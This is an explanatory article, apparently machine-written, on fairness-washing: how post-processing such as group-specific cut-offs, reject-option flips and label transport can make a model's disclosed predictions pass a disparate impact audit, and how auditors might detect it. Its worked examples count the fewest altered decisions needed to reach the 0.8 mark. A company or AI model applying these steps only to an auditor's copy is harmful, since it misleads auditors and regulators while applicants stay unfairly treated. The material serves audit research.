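# Fairness-Washing with Post-Processing: How Altered Predictions Pass a Bias Audit and How Distributional Comparison Reveals Them

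## What a fairness audit measures and what post-processing changes

Employers, banks and public agencies use trained models to help decide whom to interview, who gets a loan and whose benefit claim to investigate. A fairness audit checks whether such a model favours some groups over others. In one common form, an auditor calculates how often each group receives the favourable decision and summarises the comparison in a single number.

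Post-processing is a family of methods for improving that number without retraining the model. An engineer changes some of the scores or decisions that a trained model has produced, for instance by accepting a few more people from the group that does worse. Researchers designed these methods to reduce bias, and when a company applies one to every decision, different people get the job or the loan. But a company can also change only the answers an auditor sees and keep treating its applicants as before. This is a form of fairness-washing, which means making a model appear fair to an auditor while the decisions that users receive stay unfair.

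### The parties and the two kinds of audit

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro et al., 2025) describes an audit with three parties. The company owns the model and holds the full data. An outside auditor computes the fairness metric from whatever data the company discloses. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, oversees both and may demand the full data, recompute the metric and check whether the data the auditor saw was representative.

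In this arrangement the company chooses the audit set, the finite set of people on whom the auditor measures fairness, and hands it over as a file. Each record contains one person's features X (such as education and years of experience), their sensitive attribute S (such as sex or ethnicity) and the model's decision Ŷ, which is 1 if favourable and 0 if unfavourable. Because the company supplies the file, it could alter any column. The main safeguard is the authority's power to ask for the original data.

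In the other kind of audit, the auditor chooses the audit set, queries the company's system with it and reads the answers, without seeing the model's inner workings. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor may be a state regulator, a consulting firm or even a group of users. The company can no longer pick the people in the audit set, but it still supplies every decision. In the attack that the paper analyses, the company runs one model for its users and another for the auditor.

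That attack works only if the company can recognise an audit. It can do so easily when it prepares a data file for the auditor, but less certainly when the auditor sends queries. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the company receives all the queries at once and knows they are part of an audit, which they present as the worst case for the auditor. In practice, auditors usually send queries one at a time, through a programming interface or by scraping web pages, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that regulatory practice obliges auditors to notify platforms in advance. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the company cannot tell audit queries from ordinary traffic. The first assumption roughly fits a regulator that announces its audit and then submits every query from one account, while the second fits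 a group of users who pool the answers they got in ordinary use.

Lafargue and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker built vehicles that detected test conditions and ran cleaner during the test. There is less evidence of companies behaving differently under examination in machine learning. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two episodes at Meta. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had shared with them. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of polarization. Outsiders can therefore end up examining something other than the ordinary product, but neither episode involved a fairness metric, and a discrepancy alone does not establish intent.

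Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the word "fairwashing" in *Fairwashing* (2019), where it referred only to misleading explanations. A company with a discriminatory model can build a second, simpler model that people can read. This model imitates the original reasonably well but looks unbiased, and the company presents it as an explanation of how the original decides. In 2020, Fukuchi and colleagues showed that a company could similarly publish a curated data sample that looks fair and stays close to the biased original data. Researchers then extended the idea to the answers a company gives to an auditor's queries, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues now use "fairwashing" for any manipulation of a query audit. Biswas and colleagues also apply it to auditors who collude with a model's provider and report fabricated statistics to their fellow auditors.

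### Selection rates, the ratio and the gap

Suppose 1,000 people from two groups, A and B, apply for jobs at a company. A model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the company selects everyone who scores 0.50 or more.

| Group | Members | Selected | Rejected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 300 | 300 | 0.50 |
| B | 400 | 120 | 280 | 0.30 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, in symbols P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) for group A. The disparate impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher:

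DI = min[P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A), P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)] / max[P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A), P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)]

Here it is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. A ratio of 1 means that both groups do equally well, and the usual passing mark is 0.8. The demographic parity gap subtracts one rate from the other:

DP = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

Here the gap is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, and equal treatment would give 0. An auditor who uses the gap picks a tolerance and passes any model whose gap is within it, in either direction.

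Perfect parity is the same under both metrics, but a model can be close to it on one and far from it on the other. An employer that selects 4% of one group and 2% of the other has a gap of only 0.02 but a ratio of 0.50. Another that selects 90% and 72% has a larger gap, 0.18, but a better ratio, 0.80. A company that knows which metric the auditor will use therefore knows which one it has to improve.

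Neither formula uses information about who would have done the job well, so an auditor can estimate both metrics from the model's answers alone. Metrics such as equality of opportunity, which compares selection rates among the people who merited selection, require the auditor to know who those people are. But leaving out this information also makes the metrics fragile. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call demographic parity the easiest metric for a platform to manipulate, because a company can give the worse-off group extra favourable answers and the metric doesn't measure whether those answers make sense.

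An estimate also depends heavily on the auditor's sample. In one test by Biswas and colleagues, 20 honest auditors measured the gap of the same language model, which classified online comments as toxic or harmless. When the auditors held similar sets of comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14. When the sets differed strongly in their mix of groups and their share of toxic comments, the span grew to 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, and many auditors got the direction of the bias wrong.

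### Where the 0.8 mark comes from, and its standing in 2026

The four-fifths mark comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a hiring requirement can be illegal because of its effect on a protected group, even if the employer never looks at group membership. Lawyers call this disparate impact. On 25 August 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and several other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines include a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact, called the four-fifths rule. Agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is above that level (EEOC, 2024).

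The four-fifths rule was always looser than the pass mark that later appeared in technical papers, because a ratio above or below 0.8 never settled whether a hiring procedure was legal. An employer above the mark could still be faulted if the difference between groups was statistically and practically significant, or if it had discouraged some groups from applying. A ratio below the mark could be harmless if the numbers were small or a recruiting drive had brought in an unusual pool of candidates. An employer below the mark could also defend its procedure by showing that it measured what the job required.

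The federal government is abandoning the rule. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact liability, as Harvard Law School summarises it. The EEOC then directed its staff to close pending charges that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) cited that opinion when it removed the Guidelines from the federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, a change that matters little to private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC also plans to rescind its own version and has sent the proposal to the White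 House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gave projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for entry into effect, and noted that the agency had not yet issued a final rule.

A statute remains in force when guidelines are withdrawn. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) stresses that the disparate impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act still protect workers from unfair barriers, including those an employer creates by using AI. New York State has moved in the opposite direction from the federal government by writing disparate impact claims into its Human Rights Law, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026).

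New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a bias audit, in which the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The city sets no minimum for the resulting ratio. The law took effect in January 2023, with enforcement from 5 July of that year (Mobley and Flanagan, *New York City set to enforce AI law*, 2023). In December 2025 the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and found faults including inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department in charge has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

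The European Union's AI Act contains no such ratio. Its Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and evaluate the systems' risks and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before deployment. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those that employers, schools and lenders use, as the National Law Review reported, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. One reason for the delay, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), is that the technical standards that providers will use to comply are unfinished. Market surveillance authorities, which could act as the supervisory authority, nevertheless received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The amendments also extend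 the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Auditors need such data because they cannot compute the ratio or the gap without knowing which group each person belongs to.

### What post-processing leaves unchanged

An audit set is a sample from a joint distribution of features, group and decision, and anyone can split that distribution into two factors:

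P(X, S, Ŷ) = P(X, S) · P(Ŷ | X, S)

The first factor, P(X, S), describes how many people belong to each group and what education, experience and other features they have. The second, P(Ŷ | X, S), describes the model's decisions for a person with given features in a given group. With a fixed cut-off, the probability of selection is 1 for everyone who scores at least 0.50 and 0 for everyone else.

Post-processing changes only P(Ŷ | X, S), the distribution of decisions given features and group. The population stays the same, and so does every count or average that involves only features and groups. An auditor who checks the file against a census or the company's list of applicants will therefore find no discrepancy. Any trace of the change is in how decisions relate to features and groups, so a test of the joint distribution of all three can detect it.

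Writing the selection rate in the same terms shows that a company has another way to move it:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B) = Σₓ P(X = x | S = B) · P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, S = B)

The sum runs over all the feature combinations that occur in group B. It grows if the model treats those people better or if the file contains a larger share of people whom the model already treats well. Some of the attacks that Lafargue and colleagues construct change the make-up of the file. Among the 1,000 applicants, a company could leave every decision unchanged and quietly drop 100 of the 280 rejected members of B. The file would then show 120 selected out of 300, a rate of 0.40, and the ratio would rise to 0.80. Every remaining record would be genuine, but the file would misrepresent the applicant population.

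Post-processing reaches the same ratio without removing anyone from the file. If the company marks 40 more members of B as selected, the group's rate becomes 160 / 400 = 0.40 and the ratio becomes 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, which just meets the threshold. The gap between the groups' rates falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Forty is the fewest decisions the company can change to reach that ratio. If it instead rejected selected members of A, it would have to change 75. Matching group A's current rate would take 80 changes in B instead of 40.

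With a smaller audit set, fewer false answers are needed to pass. Suppose the auditor asks about 100 of the applicants, 60 from A and 40 from B, and the selection rates in this sample match those of the whole pool. Then 30 from A and 12 from B were selected, and four false answers raise B's count to the 16 needed to pass. Even without manipulation, if the auditor draws the 40 members of B at random, 16 or more of them will have been selected about one time in ten.

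If the company applies the change to real decisions, 40 people who would have been rejected get an offer. If it changes only the auditor's copy, those 40 people stay rejected, but the auditor still computes a ratio of 0.80. Switching any 40 of the 280 rejected members of B to an offer gives the same ratio, whether they scored 0.49 or 0.05.

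## Changing the cut-off: group-specific thresholds and the reject option method

If a company wants to select 40 more people from group B, the obvious candidates are those it only just rejected. Suppose 40 members of B score between 0.45 and 0.50. If the company lowers B's cut-off to 0.45 and leaves A's at 0.50, all 40 get an offer and the disparate impact ratio reaches 0.80.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a general method for choosing a separate cut-off for each group. The reject option method, from *Decision Theory for Discrimination-Aware Classification* (Kamiran, Karim and Zhang, 2012), instead reverses decisions inside a band around the original cut-off. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used both methods to hide sizeable gaps in simulated audits.

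### One cut-off per group

The threshold method starts from a trained model that gives each person a score R, where a higher score means a better chance of success. It leaves the model alone and replaces only the last step, in which a score becomes a decision:

Ŷ = 1 if R ≥ t_S, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise

Here t_S is the cut-off for the person's group. To choose the cut-offs, the company needs data on how scores are distributed within each group. Some versions also require the true label Y, which is 1 if the person merited the favourable decision (for example, by repaying a loan) and 0 if not. Once the cut-offs are fixed, the company needs only a person's score and group to make a decision.

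The demographic parity version needs no true labels. The company picks t_A and t_B so that

P(R ≥ t_A | S = A) = P(R ≥ t_B | S = B)

To satisfy the equation, an engineer sorts each group by score and takes the same share from the top of each list. Many pairs of cut-offs work. The company could keep A's cut-off at 0.50 and lower B's until it has made the 80 extra offers that full parity requires. Or it could hold the total number of offers fixed, as in *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026), which sets each group's cut-off so that the group's selection rate matches the overall rate. That rate is 420 / 1,000 = 0.42 here, so the company would select 252 people from A and 168 from B. Compared with the original selection, 48 members of A would lose their offers and 48 members of B would gain one.

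A company that only wants to pass an audit can stop at a ratio of 0.80 and can do the calculation on the audit set itself. In the sample of 100 applicants, it would give the four false answers to the highest-scoring members of B it had rejected.

Working down from the top of the list gives the company the best expected result for a given selection rate. Suppose it selects one member of B with a 30% chance of success and rejects another with a 40% chance. If it swaps the two decisions, B's selection rate stays the same and the company can expect a better result. It can repeat such swaps until nobody it rejects in B has a better chance than somebody it selects, which means it is using a cut-off. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. For any level of parity in selection rates, the best rule for the decision-maker is a cut-off on the probability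 of success, usually a different one for each group. This holds whether an engineer changes the data, the training or the finished model's output.

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), a single number t controls the cut-offs of both groups. In the demographic parity version, t = 0 gives everyone the ordinary cut-off of 1/2, which is the most accurate rule, and other values trade accuracy for parity. A company can therefore move t just far enough from 0 to meet an auditor's announced tolerance.

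### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Hardt and colleagues objected that a company can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. They also pointed out that if the groups differ in how often they repay loans, even a perfect predictor of repayment would violate demographic parity. They instead proposed two conditions that use the true labels.

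Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among the people who merit selection:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 1)

Equalised odds adds the same requirement for the people who do not merit it:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 0)

The rate in the first equation is the true positive rate, and the rate in the second is the false positive rate. An employer can seldom measure either one fully, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have worked. But suppose that this employer knows, and that its original decisions looked like this:

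| Group | Would do well | Selected among them | Would do badly | Selected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 180 | 400 | 120 |
| B | 100 | 75 | 300 | 45 |

The true positive rates are 0.90 for A and 0.75 for B. Suppose also that 15 of the 40 members of B who score between 0.45 and 0.50 would do well. If the company lowers B's cut-off to 0.45, it selects 90 of B's 100 capable members and achieves equal opportunity, but a demographic parity gap of 0.10 remains.

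The false positive rates still differ, at 120 / 400 = 0.30 for A and 70 / 300 = 0.23 for B. If the company lowers B's cut-off further until the false positive rates match, it will also select more capable people and raise B's true positive rate above 0.90. With A's cut-off fixed, no single cut-off for B equalises both rates.

The reason is easier to see on a graph with a group's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. Plotting a point for every possible cut-off traces the group's ROC curve, which runs from the corner where nobody is selected to the corner where everybody is. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the graph. If their curves meet only at the two corners, no useful pair of cut-offs meets this requirement. Even if the curves also cross in between, the cut-offs at that crossing may perform poorly.

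Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising. If a company tosses a weighted coin to decide which of two cut-offs applies to each person, the group's average rates fall on the straight line between two points of its curve. Varying the cut-offs and weights lets the company reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. In the example, it could select every member of B who scores at least 0.50, reject everyone below 0.35, and give those in between a 60% chance. Suppose 100 people are in between and 25 of them would do well. On average, the company selects 15 of these 25 and 45 of the other 75. In total it then selects 90 of B's 100 capable members and 90 of the 300 others, so B's rates of 0.90 and 0.30 equal A's.

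This is a wasteful way to hire, because the plain cut-off of 0.45 finds the same number of capable people in B with 20 fewer mistakes. The scores in this example predict performance better for B than for A, and the company has to give up some of that extra accuracy to satisfy equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues note that, in general, the method must classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify.

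Randomising can also be unfair to individuals. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to credit data. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being barely more likely to default than the one at 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, a probability that no white applicant could get at any score. Small and colleagues propose replacing the flat probability with one that rises smoothly with the score. Another option is to relax the fairness requirement slightly. In an example from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), allowing the groups' rates to differ by up to 0.05 removes the need for randomness.

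Demographic parity and equal opportunity each equalise only one rate across groups, so one fixed cut-off per group is enough, unless so many people share a score that the company has to accept some of them and reject others.

The three conditions can lead to very different decisions. Hardt and colleagues compared them on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers avoid default. Profit is highest when the lender chooses the most profitable cut-off for each racial group. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than other such applicants under the single cut-off, but easier under demographic parity. A company that applies demographic parity to real loans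 may therefore lose much of its profit, but one that applies it only to the predictions it gives an auditor avoids that loss.

### Reversing decisions near the cut-off

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang's method changes decisions about the people for whom the model is least certain. The company chooses a margin θ (theta) and treats everyone whose score is within θ of the cut-off as a doubtful case. Among these people, every member of the disadvantaged group gets the favourable decision and every member of the advantaged group gets the unfavourable one. All other decisions stay the same. Some papers, including one by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, call this "ROC mitigation", where ROC stands for "reject option classification" and is unrelated to the ROC curve.

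With θ = 0.05, the band runs from 0.45 to 0.55. The 40 members of B who score between 0.45 and 0.50 gain an offer. If 30 members of A score between 0.50 and 0.55, they lose theirs. A's offer rate falls to 270 / 600 = 0.45, B's rises to 160 / 400 = 0.40, and the ratio becomes 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89 after 70 reversed decisions.

The outcome is the same as if the company had set A's cut-off at 0.55 and B's at 0.45. In its basic form, the reject option method is therefore a threshold method that moves the two cut-offs apart by equal amounts. It adds an argument for changing these decisions in particular. If a person's score is an accurate probability p of success, rejecting them is a mistake with probability p and selecting them is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Reversing a rejection therefore raises the chance of a mistake by 1 − 2p, which is 0.02 for someone who scored 0.49 and 0.90 for someone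 who scored 0.05.

The argument depends on the scores being accurate. If the 40 members of B in the band had an average chance of 0.475 of doing well, reversing their rejections would add about two mistakes. In the example, only 15 of them (37.5%) would do well, so the company corrects 15 mistakes and makes 25 new ones, a net increase of 10.

Widening the band reverses more decisions and can overshoot. Suppose 66 members of A score between 0.50 and 0.60, and 75 members of B between 0.40 and 0.50. With θ = 0.10, A's rate falls to 234 / 600 = 0.39 and B's rises to 195 / 400 = 0.49. The ratio is 0.80 again, but A is now the worse-off group.

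| Rule | A's effective cut-off | B's effective cut-off | A selected | B selected | Ratio | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 300 | 120 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Lower B's cut-off | 0.50 | 0.45 | 300 | 160 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Band of 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 270 | 160 | 0.89 | 70 |
| Band of 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 234 | 195 | 0.80 | 141 |

The second and fourth rules have the same score on the ratio because it always divides the lower rate by the higher. But their demographic parity gaps differ, at 0.10 for one and about −0.10 for the other.

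The open-source toolkit AIF360 can find the right band automatically. It tries 100 possible cut-offs and 50 band widths, and its default target is a difference in selection rates between −0.05 and 0.05. In the example, the band of 0.45 to 0.55 leaves a gap of exactly 0.05, the largest that range allows.

### What stays the same and what changes

Like all post-processing, both methods leave the features, groups and true labels unchanged. In their usual forms they also keep the scores, so the model's ranking within each group stays the same. With one fixed cut-off per group, no member of B is denied a favourable prediction that a lower-scoring member of B receives.

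There are two exceptions. The first is randomising, which breaks the link between rank and outcome, so a member of B who scored 0.36 may get an offer while one who scored 0.49 does not. The second is a variant of the reject option method, included in the toolkit that *fairmodels* (2021) describes, which changes the scores themselves by reflecting them across the cut-off. A member of B who scored 0.46 moves to 0.54, and one who scored 0.49 moves to 0.51, so the weaker candidate now ranks above the stronger. This variant would be useful to a company that must show the auditor scores as well as decisions, because unaltered scores next to altered decisions would reveal the two cut-offs, whereas reflected scores are all consistent with a single cut-off of 0.50.

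The usual methods preserve the scores, so a company can also undo the adjustment. Cruz and Hardt call this "unprocessing". To compare methods fairly, they took models that already satisfied a fairness condition to some degree and chose new group cut-offs for accuracy alone, which recovered an unconstrained version of each model. After training 11,000 models on six datasets, they found that group cut-offs on the most accurate set of scores matched or beat every other method they tried, at every level of equalised odds. Their datasets were all tables of survey data, so the result may not carry over to images or text. A company facing an audit can use the same model for users and the auditor, changing only B's cut-off from 0.50 for users to 0.45 for the auditor.

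These methods most directly affect people near the cut-off, who can now get different decisions for the same score. Under the group-specific thresholds, a member of B who scored 0.47 gets an offer and a member of A with the same score does not. Under the reject option method, with a band of 0.45 to 0.55, a member of A who scored 0.54 is rejected while a member of B who scored 0.46 gets an offer. Laws against discrimination may forbid this even when the aim is to reduce a disparity.

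Error rates also change, but not always in line with selection rates. Suppose 16 of the 30 members of A who lose their offers under the band would have done well. A's true positive rate drops from 0.90 to 164 / 200 = 0.82, while B's rises to 0.90. Capable members of A are now less likely to get an offer than capable members of B, although A still has the higher selection rate. An auditor who measured demographic parity would report a small remaining bias against B, while one who measured equal opportunity would report a bias against A.

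Lowering B's cut-off to 0.45 also reduces the share of selected people in B who turn out well, from 75 / 120 = 62.5% to 90 / 160 = 56%, while A's share stays at 60%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) shows that a single, untouched cut-off also produces unequal shares, even when the scores are perfectly accurate probabilities for both groups. An auditor therefore can't treat such a difference alone as a sign of tampering.

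### Why the metric cannot reveal a changed cut-off

An auditor computes the disparate impact ratio or the demographic parity gap using only the share of people selected in each group, here 300 out of 600 and 160 out of 400.

Three companies could reach those counts, and so the same ratio of 0.80, in quite different ways. One lowered B's cut-off to 0.45. Another had no scores to work with, so it gave each of the 280 rejected members of B a one-in-seven chance of an offer, which yields 40 offers on average. Hardt and colleagues include a method of this kind for models that output only decisions, and *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) notes that chance alone then determines whose decision changes. The third collected better data on group B, trained a new model and made offers to all 25 of the capable people it had been overlooking, along with 15 others.

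An auditor with the true labels could tell these companies apart. Of the 40 additional people, about 4 would do well at the company that drew lots, 15 at the company that lowered its cut-off and 25 at the company with the better model.

Even with true labels, an audit can miss differences that matter for fairness. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score uses a feature that merely stands in for group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score is the person's income, which determines whether they can repay a loan and happens to differ between groups. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Any test that uses only those three things must give the same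 result for both. Seeing the features would not help an auditor who did not know what they meant or how they caused the outcome. Hardt and colleagues therefore warn against treating their own conditions as proof of fairness.

An auditor can also try to recover the cut-offs. Wilms and Heitz did so for a system that used US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. They estimated each person's probability with their own model, sorted people into 25 bins by that estimate, and calculated the share of each group that the system selected in each bin. The share rose at a different point for each group, as it would under group-specific cut-offs. But nobody had applied post-processing to this system. Its designers had trained it to balance accuracy against parity without giving it the sensitive attribute, and it had learned approximate group cut-offs through the other features. Wilms and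 Heitz call this a single anecdotal observation, though their theorem gives a reason to expect the same of other systems trained to make that trade-off well. Different cut-offs for A and B are therefore weak evidence that a company altered its model's predictions after training, and even weaker evidence that it did so only for the auditor.

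## Label transport: moving both groups onto a shared distribution

Label transport changes the scores so that both groups have the same distribution. A single cut-off then selects the same share of each group, wherever the company sets it. With separate cut-offs, the scores stay unchanged, so anyone who sees them can tell that group B's are lower, and the company has to work out a new pair of cut-offs if it later decides to make fewer offers.

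In *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019), Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues call this property strong demographic parity and propose a post-processing method that aims for it in order to remedy bias. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues later applied the method, under the name "Optimal Label Transport", only to the answers an auditor receives.

### Matching people by rank

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Suppose two members of B score 0.20 and 0.40, and the company wants the pair to have scores of 0.30 and 0.50. Keeping them in order moves each score by 0.10, a total of 0.20, while reversing their order moves one by 0.30 and the other by 0.10, a total of 0.40. For scores on a line, no plan requires less total movement than keeping everyone in order. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average movement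 under the plan that requires the least.

In Jiang and colleagues' method, the company first estimates how scores are distributed within each group. It then computes the barycentre, which is the distribution closest on average to all the groups' distributions, with each group weighted by its size. Finally, it gives each person the score that has the same rank in the barycentre as their old score had in their own group.

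If the company averages squared distances, the barycentre has a simple formula. Let Q_A(u) be the score below which a share u of group A falls, so that Q_A(0.5) is A's median. With 600 people in A and 400 in B, the barycentre's scores are

Q*(u) = 0.6 · Q_A(u) + 0.4 · Q_B(u)

A person in group S with score R receives the new score Q*(F_S(R)), where F_S(R) is the share of their group that scores R or less. For the 1,000 applicants, the quartiles move as follows:

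| Share of the group below | A's old score | B's old score | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.628 |

A member of A who scored 0.50 and a member of B who scored 0.40 both end up at 0.46, because each was in the middle of their own group. A member of B who scored 0.50 had outscored 70% of the group and moves up to about 0.60. Two people who both started at 0.50 can therefore finish about 0.14 apart.

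Like other post-processing, label transport changes only the scores and the decisions based on them, not people's features. Some other methods transport features, including the kind of repair that *Obtaining Fairness using Optimal Transport Theory* (2019) analyses.

Because the map preserves the order within each group, a single cut-off on the new scores is equivalent to a separate cut-off for each group on the original scores. Selecting everyone with a new score of at least 0.46 is the same as using 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. An auditor who sees only decisions therefore can't tell transport from group-specific thresholds. Seeing the scores would not help, because transported scores, like reflected ones, are consistent with a single cut-off. They also give the groups equal selection rates at any cut-off.

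### Plain distance and squared distance

Jiang and colleagues use the plain distance rather than its square because the average distance that scores move equals the share of decisions the company can expect to change if it doesn't yet know its cut-off. For example, if a person's score moves from 0.40 to 0.50, their decision changes only when the cut-off lies between those two values. A cut-off drawn at random between 0 and 1 lands there 10% of the time, which equals the distance moved. They prove that transport to the plain-distance barycentre minimises the expected share of changed decisions among all ways of giving the groups identical distributions.

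The choice between plain and squared distance matters a great deal when there are only two groups. Group A's median is 0.50 and group B's is 0.40. Moving both to 0.46 gives a weighted plain distance of 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.048, while moving only B, to 0.50, gives 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040. With squared distance, moving both gives the smaller total, 0.0024 compared with 0.0040. Squaring penalises a few large moves more than many small ones, so it spreads the change over both groups.

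The same comparison holds at every rank, so the plain-distance barycentre here is A's own distribution. B's quartiles become 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and A's scores don't change. Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023), in *Wasserstein medians*, show that when one of two distributions has more than half the weight, that distribution is the plain-distance barycentre. If the weights are equal, any blend of the two is equally good. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) notes that the squared-distance barycentre of scores on a line, by contrast, is always unique.

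The rule does not depend on which group is worse off. It raises B's scores here because A is larger, but if B were larger, it would lower A's scores to B's level. Jiang and colleagues computed their barycentres approximately, so their results may not follow this pattern exactly.

### Transporting yes-or-no decisions

A company that has only decisions of 1 or 0 can still rank the people in each group by putting those it rejected below those it selected. In A, the bottom 50% have a 0 and the rest have a 1. In B, the bottom 70% have a 0 and the rest have a 1. The squared-distance formula gives everyone below the 50% mark a 0 and everyone above the 70% mark a 1. People between the two marks get 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

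A job offer is either made or not, so the company has to turn the value of 0.6 back into a decision. One way is to give each person between the marks a 60% chance of an offer. On average, 48 of the 120 selected people in this range in A lose their offers, and 48 of the 80 rejected people in this range in B gain one. Both groups end up with a selection rate of 0.42, and the total stays at 420 offers, but the company has reversed 96 decisions. A company with scores can avoid the lottery by using group cut-offs that keep the total fixed, which give the same counts.

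The company could instead round 0.6 up to 1. All 120 people in A would keep their offers and all 80 in B would gain one. This is the same as the plain-distance solution. Both groups would have a rate of 0.50 after only 80 reversals, but the company would make 500 offers instead of 420.

For any common rate r between 0.30 and 0.50, the smallest number of reversals is

600 · (0.50 − r) + 400 · (r − 0.30) = 180 − 200r

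Raising the common rate by 0.01 removes six reversals in A and adds four in B, so the total number of reversals is lowest when B's rate rises to match A's.

| How the company reaches parity | Common rate | A selected | B selected | Total | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise B to A's rate | 0.50 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 80 |
| Move scores to the squared-distance barycentre, keep the 0.50 cut-off | about 0.45 | 270 | 180 | 450 | 90 |
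| Keep the total number of offers | 0.42 | 252 | 168 | 420 | 96 |
| Lower A to B's rate | 0.30 | 180 | 120 | 300 | 120 |

The row with a rate of 0.45 assumes that scores are spread evenly between the values given so far.

An employer with 420 vacancies has a good reason to accept the 16 extra reversals, but a company that alters only the auditor's copy does not, because it never has to honour the additional offers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that a manipulative company looks for a fair set of answers that flips as few of the original ones as possible. By that standard, the version with 96 reversals is a poor choice.

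### The optimality results of 2020 and their assumptions

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) independently prove that the squared-distance version is the most accurate way to reach parity in regression, where the model predicts a number such as a salary.

The proof starts from the best possible predictor η, which gives the average outcome for people with the same features and group. The expected squared error of any other predictor g splits into two parts:

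E(Y − g)² = E(Y − η)² + E(g − η)²

No model can remove the first part, so the most accurate fair predictor is the one closest to η in squared distance among those with the same distribution in every group. For a given target distribution, matching ranks minimises this distance, and the barycentre is the target that makes it smallest. The extra error that parity causes equals the weighted average of the squared Wasserstein distances from the groups' distributions to the barycentre.

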